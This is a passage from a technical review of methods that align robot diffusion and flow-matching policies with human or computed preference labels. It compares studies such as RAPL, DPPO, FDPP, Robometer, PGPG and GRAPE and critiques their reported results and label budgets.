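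Suppose each trajectory has 50 steps and the policy has learned a reward gap of just 0.1 at every step. The totals then differ by 5, and the weight on the gradient falls to 0.007. A separate comparison at each state would still have a weight of 0.48, about 70 times as much. Learning from whole trajectories nearly stops, although the policy barely distinguishes good from bad actions at any single state. The totals would also differ by 5 if the policy had learned a large gap at one easy moment and none when the robot dropped the object. Long trajectories also do not fit into memory, so training has to skip some of their states.

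In their robot trials, Wu and colleagues found that comparisons at each state raised success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points over a trajectory-level version. However, they trained that version with FlowPRO's proximal regulariser instead of GRAPE's original DPO loss. When applied to a trajectory's total reward, the regulariser keeps that total near zero. A total of 0.76 over 50 steps averages only 0.015 per step, so the regulariser may have added to the dilution.

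Comparisons at each state also have a drawback, because someone or something has to supply the missing judgements. RoDiF applies the trajectory's label to every step. Wu and colleagues start from states on the failed trajectory and compute a smooth movement back to the human correction, which then serves as the preferred chunk even though no person judged it. CPL avoids adding judgements by keeping the sum over the clip, which is 64 steps long in its simulated manipulation experiments. If people judge a clip by its total regret, the sum is the correct model of their label, and any finer comparison adds information that they did not give. Comparisons at each state give a stronger training signal than the sum does, but that signal may be wrong at many states.

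### What the theory guarantees

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if comparisons are unlimited, the labels follow the regret model, and the network is flexible enough to represent that policy. Rafailov and colleagues' result for DPO similarly relies on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. Neither proof gives a number of labels that would be enough. For limited data, Hejna and colleagues prove only that the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. This guarantee is weak because, in their setting, any policy is optimal for a reward proportional to its own log-probability.

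Sparse feedback provides far fewer comparisons than there are possible states and actions, so many policies fit the labels equally well. The regulariser, the reference policy and how the network generalises determine which of these policies training finds. The proofs for DPO and CPL assume exact log-probabilities. No theorem shows that velocity error ranks a robot's actions correctly after training has changed the policy, or that an anchor on a few labelled chunks preserves the movements between them. Classifier-free guidance, which steers a policy by combining two of its predictions, avoids log-probabilities in the loss but needs its own derivation.

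The effect of wrong labels also needs to be tested experimentally. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the label, which corrects the policy's worst mistakes when the labels are right. But among mislabeled pairs, the ones that the policy already ranks correctly by the widest margin change it the most, and with only a few dozen labels there may be too few correct ones to outweigh them.

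## Experiments that reduce the labels a reward model needs

Once a reward model predicts a person's judgements well, it can compare thousands of new rollouts, or score every step of reinforcement learning, without more human labels. But first it has to learn which parts of a camera image matter to the person and how they affect the score. A network that learns both from raw images usually needs hundreds or thousands of human comparisons. Researchers have cut that number mainly by starting from networks that already extract useful features from images.

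### Spending the labels on the vision encoder

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, use human labels only to find out which visual features matter. Their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), tunes a vision encoder, a pretrained network that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The reward then measures how closely the robot's embeddings match those of a video that shows preferred behaviour. It works in four steps:

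1. A person ranks three videos of the task. The best one, $i$, becomes the anchor. RAPL takes the ranking to mean that the second-best video, $j$, is more like the anchor than the worst one, $k$.
2. Training adjusts the encoder $\phi$ until distances between embedded videos agree with the rankings. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of scores:

$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

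3. The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto another. Each of a video's $T$ frames carries a weight of $1/T$. Moving weight between two frames costs more the further apart their embeddings are. The plan $\mu^*$ with the lowest total cost states how much weight goes from each frame of one video to each frame of the other.
4. During policy training, each frame $o_t$ earns the negative of its own share of the cost of matching the preferred video $o^+$:

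$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} \mu^*_{t,t'}\; c\left(\phi(o_t),\phi(o^+_{t'})\right)$$

In most of the simulations, the encoder was ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on photographs. Tian and colleagues trained only a new final layer, which converts 512 features into 32 numbers, and froze the rest. They therefore used the labels to train about 16,000 weights instead of the network's 11 million.

The claim that RAPL needs half the human data comes from these simulations, in which a script with access to the true reward ranked the videos. In the main test, a Franka robot arm had to push objects to a goal area together instead of one at a time. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL's reward trained a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time, similar to a policy trained on the true reward. The baseline was a network that maps images directly to a reward, as in the full preference-based pipeline. It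 did much worse with the same 150 triplets and still fell short with 300. The paper reports a 75% advantage for RAPL over the 300-triplet baseline, which must be a relative figure because RAPL reached only 70%. That would put the baseline's success rate at about 40% with 300 triplets, although the paper describes the baseline's gain from the extra labels as slight.

"Half" therefore compares two methods that reached different results, and the true saving could be larger. RAPL's success fell slowly as labels became scarcer, to about 65% with 100 triplets, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. But these counts omit the ten expert demonstrations that RAPL's reward used, which a direct reward model does not need. The script also selected videos so that good, mediocre and bad ones were about equally common, which on a real robot would require already knowing how good each video is. Each triplet contains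 three pairwise comparisons, so 150 triplets provide up to 450 pairs.

Matching a good video is of little use if the embedding gives too much weight to the wrong things. The best evidence for tuning the encoder comes from a comparison by Tian and colleagues in which only the encoder changed. They computed the same optimal-transport reward with five encoders that had not learned from preferences, and none of the resulting policies succeeded much more than 10% of the time, even though one of the encoders had trained on 500 demonstrations of the task.

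The tuned encoder also worked for other robot bodies. After tuning on videos of the Franka arm, it supplied the reward for a Kuka arm, and the policy again did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In a simpler two-dimensional world, an encoder tuned on a short stick-shaped robot supplied the reward for training a longer one. The longer robot grouped objects successfully about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the short one, because a longer stick keeps objects together more easily. The reward therefore did not limit the new robot to the old one's performance. It probably transferred because RAPL's embedding depended mostly on the objects and the goal area, whereas the direct reward model's also depended heavily on the arm. All of these transfers were in simulation.

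### Twenty rankings on a real robot

The simulated policies were not generative, and they received the true positions of objects instead of images. The hardware trials used diffusion policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of one task. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to hold a bag of chips by its edge without crushing the chips, and to take a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl.

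For each task, a user gave 20 rankings of the policy's rollouts. RAPL tuned its encoder on them and used the resulting reward to produce 200 synthetic rankings. The DPO loss then updated the policy on pairs of action sequences the policy had sampled from the same starting observation. The trials therefore involved no reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 15 test layouts in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour.

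| Source of the rankings for DPO | Human rankings per task | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before alignment) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The person | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The claim that RAPL needs five times less data comes from comparing its 20 human rankings with the 100 used for DPO without a reward model. On average, both raised approval from 0.27 to 0.67, while a direct reward model trained on the same 20 rankings brought no improvement. This is a striking result for so few labels, but the experiment did not test DPO on only 20 or 50 human rankings without a reward model, so 100 may have been more than it needed. Each task was also tested on only 15 layouts, so a difference of 0.1 amounts to one or two attempts.

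The demonstrations deliberately included several ways of doing each task, so the preferred behaviour was already within the policy's effective support and DPO only had to make it more common. Tian and colleagues report that 200 rankings for one task take about a day to collect, so using 20 rankings instead of 100 saves roughly 0.4 days per task. Collecting the 100 demonstrations takes additional time either way.

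### Reinforcement learning through the denoising steps

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO), treat every denoising step as a decision, much as D3PO does for preference labels, so reinforcement learning never needs the probability of a finished chunk. The log-probability of the step from $a^k$ to $a^{k-1}$ depends on how far $a^{k-1}$ lands from the centre $\mu_\theta$ of that step's bell curve:

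$$\log \pi_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,s) = \text{constant} - \frac{\left\|a^{k-1}-\mu_\theta(a^k,k,s)\right\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

A rollout becomes a longer chain of decisions. If the robot takes 200 steps, executes eight actions per chunk and generates each chunk in ten denoising steps, the chain has 25 × 10 = 250 decisions. Only finished chunks move the robot, so only they can earn a reward, but every denoising step shares the credit:

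$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^{k-1}\mid a_t^k,s_t)\right]$$

Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the reward earned from chunk $t$ onwards, minus the reward a second network predicted from the state $s_t$. DPPO also gives less weight to the earlier, noisier denoising steps. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much changing a decision's probability can improve the objective in one update.

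Ren and colleagues found that DPPO was the strongest of the methods they compared on simulated manipulation, although other researchers had expected the longer chain to make learning inefficient. They attribute this partly to how the policy explores. Each denoising step adds noise but also moves the chunk back towards the demonstrated movements, so the robot tries variations on sensible behaviour. Without that noise there is no bell curve to evaluate, so a flow-matching policy that takes deterministic Euler steps would need added noise before the same formula could apply.

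In one test, Ren and colleagues pretrained a diffusion policy on 50 demonstrations of furniture assembly, improved it with reinforcement learning in simulation, and ran it on a real robot without further training. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. A Gaussian policy trained the same way reached 88% success in simulation but failed every real attempt. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve a diffusion policy, but they don't show how many preference labels that would take, because the reward came from the simulator's record of completed stages.

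### Labels on single states

Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, developed a similar update at about the same time and combined it with a reward learned from people. They ran the base policy in simulation and drew random pairs of single moments from its rollouts. A person marked the better of each pair, and a reward model $\hat{r}$ learned from the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. A chunk's reward is the sum over the $n$ states it leads to, and PPO then maximises

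$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat{r}(s_{t+j})\right] - \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\left\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{base}}\right\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right]$$

The second term penalises the policy for diverging from the base policy. At each denoising step, it is the KL divergence between the two policies' Gaussian distributions, which have the same variance but different means. The sum over steps is an upper bound on the divergence between the policies' distributions over finished action chunks. Unlike DPO, FDPP computes this penalty on samples from the current policy, so it applies to whatever actions the policy currently produces.

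Chen and colleagues tested three preferences: keeping the robot out of a corner of the Push-T table, stacking two blocks with their centres close together, and stacking them with their edges aligned. Each reward model used 1,024 labelled pairs. Labelling that many pairs would take 51 to 85 minutes at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano's contractors needed for video clips.

| Preference | Measure | Before | After | Task success, before and after |
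|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the corner | Rollouts that stay out | 0% | 100% | 98%, 90% |
| Centre the blocks | Final offset | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 88%, 92% |
| Align the blocks | Final angle | 33° | 21° | 88%, 96% |

The paper's conclusions make sense only if the first row's percentages are the share of rollouts that stay out of the corner. The paper describes them as the share that enter it, which would mean that training achieved the opposite of its aim. The detour around the corner lengthened the average rollout from 58 to 120 steps.

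The Push-T reward did not cover pushing the block, so only the penalty preserved that skill. With a small penalty weight $\alpha$, the policy followed the new reward and success fell sharply, while a large weight left the policy almost unchanged. The weight had no such simple effect on the stacking tasks, where the preferences helped with the task itself.

FDPP shows that the complete pipeline can work on a diffusion policy, but it gives little evidence of how few labels are enough, because it reports results only for 1,024 pairs. Each preference also depends on only one or two numbers: the gripper's position, the distance between the blocks or the angle between them. Anyone with access to those numbers could have written the reward in a few lines of code. The update also scores each chunk only by the states inside it, whereas DPPO counts everything that happens later.

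### Moving the cost into pretraining

A reward model that already works on many robots could need no new labels. Two such models appeared in early 2026, both built on Qwen3-VL, an open model that handles images, video and text. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained theirs to score a finished rollout from 1 to 5 by how fully it accomplished the instruction. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so they created failures by taking the video of a successful rollout and either pairing it with an instruction the robot had not carried out or cutting it short. The training set had 45,072 examples, including some natural failures that people had scored. Without the created failures, the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

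Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used over a million trajectories from 21 robot bodies. Their model learns to predict progress within successful demonstrations, where a frame halfway through counts as 50%. It also learns to pick the better of two trajectories, with labels that come from the data itself:

- A success beats a failure at the same instruction.
- A rollout that follows the instruction beats one that does a different task.
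- A video played forwards beats one that runs partly in reverse.

Liang and colleagues compared the model's ranking of failed, mediocre and successful attempts with the true order, using robots and scenes outside the training data. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Progress prediction alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

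Both teams then used their models as the reward for reinforcement learning on real robots. The algorithm, DSRL, leaves the diffusion or flow-matching policy frozen and learns to choose its initial noise. The table shows success over 20 attempts per task.

| Study | Task | Before | Human reward | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Move a toy | 5% | 75% | 50% | – |
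| Lee and colleagues | Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Single-stage task | 20% | – | 55% | 85% |
| Liang and colleagues | Two-stage task | 20% | – | 20% | 70% |

In the first two rows, the human reward was a person's verdict on whether each attempt succeeded. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person gave at least 86 verdicts per task. When RoboReward replaced all of these verdicts, results were 25 percentage points lower on the toy task and 10 lower on the drawer task. Liang and colleagues used the smaller version of RoboReward and report that it often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Training with Robometer took at most 45 minutes on the single-stage task, and people only had to reset the scene.

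The models still rely on human effort, since people demonstrated a large share of those trajectories for earlier projects. Preference labels can also express more than the models learned. The models were trained to compare how far rollouts get with the instruction, so they can replace a person who records successes. A user who wants the chips to stay whole still has to say so in the instruction or through labels. Liang and colleagues show that Robometer adapts well to a new domain, but they used about 11,000 trajectories to adapt it.

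### What the encoder has to represent

Labels change only how RAPL's final layer combines the features it receives from the frozen layers. If those features are $h(o)$ and the final layer is a matrix $W$, the embedding is $\phi(o) = W\,h(o)$. Two images with the same features have the same embedding for any $W$, so no number of labels can make the reward distinguish them. Twenty rankings were enough for the chip bag because the place where the gripper held it was visible and the encoder represented it. If the user had cared about grip force, two videos with different grip forces could have looked the same until the chips broke.

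When the relevant feature is missing, the network fits the labels using other differences between the videos, such as the lighting or the position of the arm. With 20 rankings, some irrelevant feature is likely to fit quite well by chance, and the resulting reward can then produce 200 synthetic labels that repeat the mistake.

Optimal transport compares two collections of frames and ignores their order. Suppose a preferred video shows an empty bowl and then a full one. A rollout that starts with a full bowl and empties it contains the same two frames, so the matching cost is zero and the total reward is as high as it can be. An encoder that processes one image at a time cannot correct this. FDPP's reward adds up scores for individual states, so it similarly cannot capture a preference about smoothness or sequence.

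Encoders that process whole clips can represent some of this. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, embed each short clip with a network pretrained on large collections of human activity videos. They start from ten labelled pairs and use optimal transport to find which unlabelled clips resemble which labelled ones. If one clip in a new pair resembles the preferred clips and the other resembles the rejected ones, the method labels the first clip as preferred. In simulation, where a script supplied the ten labels, the method used 10,000 pairs for walking tasks and 50,000 for manipulation. Ten labels can cover this many pairs only if clips that are close together in the embedding deserve the same judgement.

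*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a person or a larger model to label comparisons in simulated manipulation tasks when the embedding gives an unclear answer. This saves labels when the embedding represents the preference. When it does not, the embedding may favour the wrong clip with high confidence, and the system then does not request a label.

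General reward models make this kind of confident mistake. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared the scores of three earlier models with human scores of real rollouts. On picking and placing, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tool use, they agreed with people on 52% to 62% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three rewards kept rising. Similarly, in an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead, and the two versions of RoboReward scored the attempt 4 and 5 out of 5.

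Tian and colleagues attribute the models' errors to a shortage of failures in the training data. Describing typical failures in words to one of the models hardly improved its rankings, but showing it videos of real failures raised its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, it also needed an example of how the reward should fall as a failure happens, which raised accuracy by about 10%. Another possible explanation is that cameras do not record force, touch or sound, a limit that Liang and colleagues acknowledge for Robometer. But the people in Tian's comparison judged the same rollouts accurately without force or touch readings, so much of the information the models missed must have been visible.

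A label can be ambiguous even when the encoder represents everything relevant. If one rollout is faster and the other gentler, an overall preference does not show which quality decided it, and a small set of labels may never separate the two. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities they are judging, such as speed or care, and give a separate preference for each. One reward model takes the name of the quality as an extra input, and the policy learns to act on several of these scores at once. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this beat methods based on success labels or single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. Because people judge each pair of rollouts on several qualities, a budget stated in pairs would understate the number of judgements.

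## Simulation experiments with computed preference labels

In a simulator, a program can replace the human judge and label the better behaviour in thousands of pairs at almost no cost. Researchers can also test the resulting policy on hundreds of rollouts instead of the 15 or 20 typical on a real robot. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, simulates the judges because evaluating new algorithms with real people would be too slow and expensive.

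The usual program, called a scripted teacher, labels whichever clip earned more of the simulator's reward as the preferred one. *RIME* (2024) also describes versions that label two clips as tied when they earned nearly the same reward, or skip the comparison when both earned little. A scripted teacher is useful only for experiments, because the real world has no built-in reward. Other programs compute labels from demonstrations, camera images or a description of the task, which could also be available to a real robot. Experiments with these programs test the labels as well as the training method.

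### Measuring progress against a demonstration

Progress-Guided Preference Generation (PGPG), which Luu and colleagues published in October 2026, scores a policy's rollouts by how far they progress along a demonstrated path. It measures progress with ordered coverage alignment (ORCA), a technique from earlier work on imitating a single video. ORCA treats the demonstration's $N$ frames as subgoals that the robot should reach in order.

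The program first compares every frame $o_t$ of the rollout with every frame $\tilde{o}_j$ of the demonstration:

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda\, d(o_t,\tilde{o}_j)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two images' embeddings, which come from a pretrained vision encoder called R3M, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the match fades with distance. Identical frames give a match of 1. The coverage $C_{t,j}$ then measures how well the rollout has passed through the first $j$ subgoals in order by time $t$, starting from $C_{t,0}=1$:

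$$C_{t,j} = \max\left\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\right\}$$

The maximum preserves the best coverage so far, so a robot that moves more slowly than the demonstrator loses nothing. The progress score $g_t$ combines coverage of all the earlier subgoals with the match to the last one:

$$g_t = C_{t,N-1}\,P_{t,N}$$

Ordered coverage can distinguish filling a bowl from emptying it, which RAPL's optimal-transport reward could not do because it ignored the order of the frames. Suppose the demonstration shows an empty bowl and then a full one, and two frames that differ have a match of 0.1. A rollout that fills the bowl ends with a score of $1 \times 1 = 1$. A rollout that empties it scores $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ at the first frame, because it has not yet covered the empty bowl, and $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ at the second, because it no longer matches the full one.

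The formula for the progress score guarantees only that the coverage never decreases, although Luu and colleagues describe the whole score as never decreasing. The match to the last frame can fall again, for example if the robot knocks over a stack it has just finished.

### From progress to labels

The score at each step includes all the progress made before it. If the program added up these scores to compare two clips, it would reward a clip for work done before the clip began:

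| | Progress before the clip | Progress at its four steps | Sum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A: the robot waits beside a nearly finished stack | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| Clip B: the robot reaches, grasps and lifts | 0.10 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.50 |

The sum favours clip A, in which nothing happens. PGPG instead rewards each step by the increase in progress, $g_t - g_{t-1}$. When the program adds these increases over a clip $\sigma$ of $L$ steps, the intermediate scores cancel and only the two ends remain:

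$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{k=t+1}^{t+L}\left(g_k - g_{k-1}\right) = g_{t+L} - g_t$$

Clip B now wins by 0.50.

A single demonstration would penalise a rollout that takes a different but equally good route. PGPG therefore computes the gain against $M$ demonstrations and keeps the largest:

$$R(\sigma) = \max_{m}\, R(\sigma,\tilde{\tau}_m)$$

The program takes this maximum separately for each clip, so a rollout can follow one demonstrator at first and another later. On the hardest of the three tasks with detailed rewards, averaging over the demonstrations instead reduced success from 72% to 53%. The $M$ references are the shortest demonstrations available, which probably builds in a preference for direct routes that nobody expressed in a label.

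Finally, the program discards any pair whose gains differ by less than a threshold. Luu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and used the highest one that left at least 1,000 pairs on the two easiest tasks and 5,000 on the others. The progress score runs from 0 to 1, so at a threshold of 0.6, if neither clip loses progress, the preferred clip must gain at least 0.6. The remaining labels mostly separate clips that accomplish a large part of the task from clips that accomplish little, and don't capture smaller differences. The policy then trains on these pairs with the CPL loss, using prediction error in place of log-probability.

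### Results on five simulated tasks

The main experiments used Robomimic, a benchmark of tabletop tasks with human demonstrations. The robot lifts a cube (Lift), moves a drink can (Can), puts a square nut on a rod (Square), passes a hammer between two arms (Transport), or assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it (Tool Hang). Luu and colleagues trained a base policy for each task until it succeeded about 40% of the time, then recorded 500 of its rollouts. They also used about 120 demonstrations per task, or 80 for Tool Hang. The policies received the positions of the robot and the objects, and only the labelling program used images.

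The table gives success rates for a diffusion policy with different label sources. Each figure averages three training runs with 50 test rollouts each.

| Source of labels | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 44% | 43% | 39% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Summed ORCA scores | 32% | 71% | 42% | 47% | 41% |
| ORCA gains (PGPG) | 97% | 89% | 72% | 59% | 56% |
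| Robometer | 39% | 85% | 40% | 28% | 31% |

Double counting is a problem in practice as well as in theory. On Lift, training on summed scores made the policy worse. Taking differences instead did not help with every progress measure, and it reduced success on three of the five tasks when progress was measured with dynamic time warping, an older way of aligning two sequences.

Robometer, the general reward model from early 2026, matched PGPG's result only on Can and took about 31 times as long to score a rollout. But Robometer relied on its general training, whereas PGPG could compare each rollout with demonstrations of the same task in the same simulator. Replacing PGPG's R3M encoder with SigLIP2, a general image-and-text encoder, reduced success on Square from 72% to 43%, barely above the base policy.

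The most informative baseline was trained in the same way but took its labels from the simulator's true reward. It had 1,000 labels on Lift, Can and Square, where the reward measures progress in detail. It had 5,000 on Transport and Tool Hang, where the reward gives almost the same score to many different clips, so the labels contained little information. PGPG did about as well as this baseline on the first three tasks, except with a flow-matching policy on Square, and better on the other two. A person might have distinguished the clips from those two tasks easily, so the result does not show that PGPG's labels are better than human ones. PGPG also had more labels on Square, where it kept at least 5,000 pairs compared with the baseline's 1,000.

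PGPG also beat reinforcement learning with DPPO, but Luu and colleagues limited DPPO to about the same 500 rollouts. That comparison is reasonable for a real robot, where rollouts are hard to collect, but it shows little about what reinforcement learning could achieve with the many more rollouts a simulator can easily provide.

Raising the discard threshold made the labels agree more often with the true reward but left fewer of them. In a test of several thresholds, success peaked at 0.6. At 0.95, the labels were almost perfectly accurate, but there were so few that the policy performed much worse. Clip length involved a similar tradeoff. On Square, clips of 100 steps gave 54% success and clips of 150 or 200 steps gave 71% to 72%, probably because short clips contain too little progress to compare.

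Computing the labels takes few reference demonstrations. On Lift and Square, success rose quickly as the number of references grew from one to ten and levelled off between 10 and 20. The policy also trains on clips from a larger set of demonstrations. Cutting this set from 120 demonstrations to 40 barely changed success on Lift and Can but lowered it from 72% to 57% on Square, which removed almost half of the improvement over the base policy. With no demonstrations in the training set, success on Lift fell to 33%, even though the program still used demonstrations to compute the labels. Cutting the number of rollouts from 500 to 125 mattered less, with success still at 92% on Lift and 66% on Square.

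### Five demonstrations per task on a large model

Luu and colleagues also applied PGPG to NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, training one policy on all ten simulated tasks in the LIBERO-10 benchmark. Each task has two steps, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The researchers first fine-tuned the released model on five demonstrations per task, then recorded 20 rollouts per task with the fine-tuned model. Of those 200 rollouts, 75 succeeded.

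For each task, the program compared 10,000 pairs of clips. Half paired a demonstration with a rollout, and half paired two rollouts. Both clips in a pair had to start at nearly the same level of progress. With a discard threshold of 0.1, 47,878 pairs remained. They came from only 250 trajectories, so each trajectory contributed to about 380 comparisons on average, and many of the clips must have overlapped. Training updated only the part of the model that generates actions. It also gave the rejected clip a weight of 0.25, the remedy Hejna and colleagues had proposed to stop both clips from becoming less likely.

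PGPG raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%. Training the policy further to imitate the demonstrations and the 75 successful rollouts reached 64.8%. PGPG's advantage of 7.3 percentage points varied by 3.6 points across the three training runs. Its largest gain was on putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, where success rose from 18% to 65%. Imitating successes worked better on two of the ten tasks, including placing a book in a desk organiser, where it reached 73% and PGPG reached 59%.

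Neither method helped with putting two coffee pots on a stove. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 3% of its test attempts, and PGPG in 1%. None of the 20 recorded rollouts of this task had succeeded, so the five demonstrations were the only examples of a complete solution. This fits the limit that DPO's derivation implies for behaviour outside the policy's effective support.

The simulator supplied the success labels that the imitation baseline required. On a real robot, the person who resets the scene would have to provide these labels, 20 yes-or-no judgments per task. PGPG saves only that labeling, so its gain in success matters more than this saving.

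### Labels from estimated regret

FKPD, the 2024 method with a forward KL penalty, was an early attempt to train diffusion policies directly on preferences. Shan and colleagues took its manipulation data from simulated experiments by Hejna and colleagues, who had recorded 2,500 episodes for each of six tasks using a trained agent that succeeded about half the time. Another trained agent estimated the regret of 64-step clips from these episodes, and the clip with less regret in each pair was labeled as preferred.

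The data came in two versions, one comparing every pair of 2,500 clips (about 3.1 million pairs) and one using each of 20,000 clips once (10,000 pairs). FKPD had the highest success rate on four of the six tasks with either version. With the 10,000 pairs, it averaged 71% over the six tasks, compared with 68% for CPL with a Gaussian policy and 51% for imitation of the preferred clips. A reward model followed by reinforcement learning on the recorded data, a version of the full preference-based pipeline without new rollouts, averaged 63%.

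The small lead over CPL may come from the diffusion policy rather than the loss, because the experiment changed both. The labels also suit CPL unusually well, because the program chose by regret, which is how CPL assumes preferences are made. On six sets of walking data, FKPD and the reward-model method each scored higher on three. None of these results shows how FKPD performs with sparse feedback, since even the smaller version has 10,000 comparisons per task.

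### Labels from the stages of a task

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, let large pretrained models write the judging program. They tested it on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that outputs actions as tokens, like words in a sentence. OpenVLA is not a diffusion or flow-matching policy, so the probability of each action is easy to compute. The labels come about in four steps:

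1. A model that handles images and text divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Image models locate the relevant objects.
2. GPT-4o, a language model, writes a short cost function for each stage. For grasping, the cost may be the distance between the gripper and the grape.
3. The policy attempts each task five times, and the program scores every attempt $\tau$.
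4. The best and the worst attempt form a preference pair.

The score adds up three parts:

$$R(\tau) = 0.01\,\log\pi(\tau) + 0.01\prod_i e^{-C_i} + 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ succeeds}]$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$, and $\log \pi(\tau)$ is the attempt's log-probability under the policy, so the score favours behaviour that is already likely under the policy. Training then uses GRAPE's whole-trajectory version of the DPO loss, which Zhang and colleagues call trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO).

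With preference data from 80 simulated trajectories, the success rate over 19 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Most of the tasks involved objects or instructions that the policy had not trained on. Pairing random successes with random failures gave only 35%, so most of the gain came from ranking the attempts more finely. The success rate was 34% without the success term in the score and 37% without the stage costs.

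This last result is hard to reconcile with the published weights, which Zhang and colleagues chose so that all three parts would contribute comparably. If the costs are zero or positive, as in the published examples, the product of exponentials cannot exceed 1. Success adds 2 to the score, while the stage costs can then add at most 0.01, so they could decide the ranking only between attempts that are otherwise almost tied.

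GRAPE also shows that computed labels can cover more than task success. For safety, the language model wrote penalties that rise when the gripper comes too close to an obstacle. In simulation, training with these penalties reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 67% to 46% and raised the success rate from 28% to 37%. Training for task completion alone raised the success rate further, to 43%, but 60% of attempts still had collisions.

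*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, December 2025) compares trajectories stage by stage. It applies fixed rules to the simulator's state to find where each stage begins. For instance, grasping starts when the gripper touches the object, and transport starts when the object rises above a small height. The method compares two attempts at a stage only if the robot completed the previous stage. The preference data had 50 pairs of trajectories per task, which a program labelled by success or total reward.

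For each stage $k$, the method takes the average log-probability ratio $q$ and subtracts a multiple of the stage's cost $\ell_k$, such as the average distance to the object:

$$\hat{q}(\tau^{(k)}) = q(\tau^{(k)}) - \lambda\,\ell_k(\tau^{(k)})$$

The difference between the two attempts' $\hat{q}$ goes into a DPO loss. As published, the formula directs training away from the stages where the attempts differ most, although Xu and colleagues say the cost directs training towards them. The cost does not depend on the policy's weights, so it changes only how strongly a pair counts. If the preferred attempt has a much lower cost, its $\hat{q}$ is already far ahead, and the loss gives the pair little weight, as if the policy had largely learned it. With the loss's scaling factor set to 1, a penalty gap of 1 lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.27. The gains over TPO may therefore come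 from the division into stages, but the main comparison changes both the stages and the cost at once.

The table shows average success over four tasks in each of two simulators, SimplerEnv and ManiSkill3. The last two rows show results for PPO, either with the simulator's reward for success alone or with added rewards for progress within each stage.

| Training after imitation | SimplerEnv, OpenVLA | SimplerEnv, $\pi_{0.5}$ | ManiSkill3, OpenVLA | ManiSkill3, $\pi_{0.5}$ |
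|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 57% | 15% | 26% |
| TPO | 44% | 54% | 18% | 23% |
| Stage-aware preferences | 52% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Stage-aware reinforcement learning | 95% | 85% | 93% | 87% |

TPO made $\pi_{0.5}$, the only flow-matching model in the comparison, worse in both simulators. This version of TPO divides each trajectory's total by its length, so the loss is unlikely to have saturated the way Wu and colleagues describe for long trajectories. Stage-aware preferences improved on imitation everywhere, but by at most ten percentage points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Xu and colleagues tested the preference-trained policies every 1,000 steps on the same benchmark and reported the best result.

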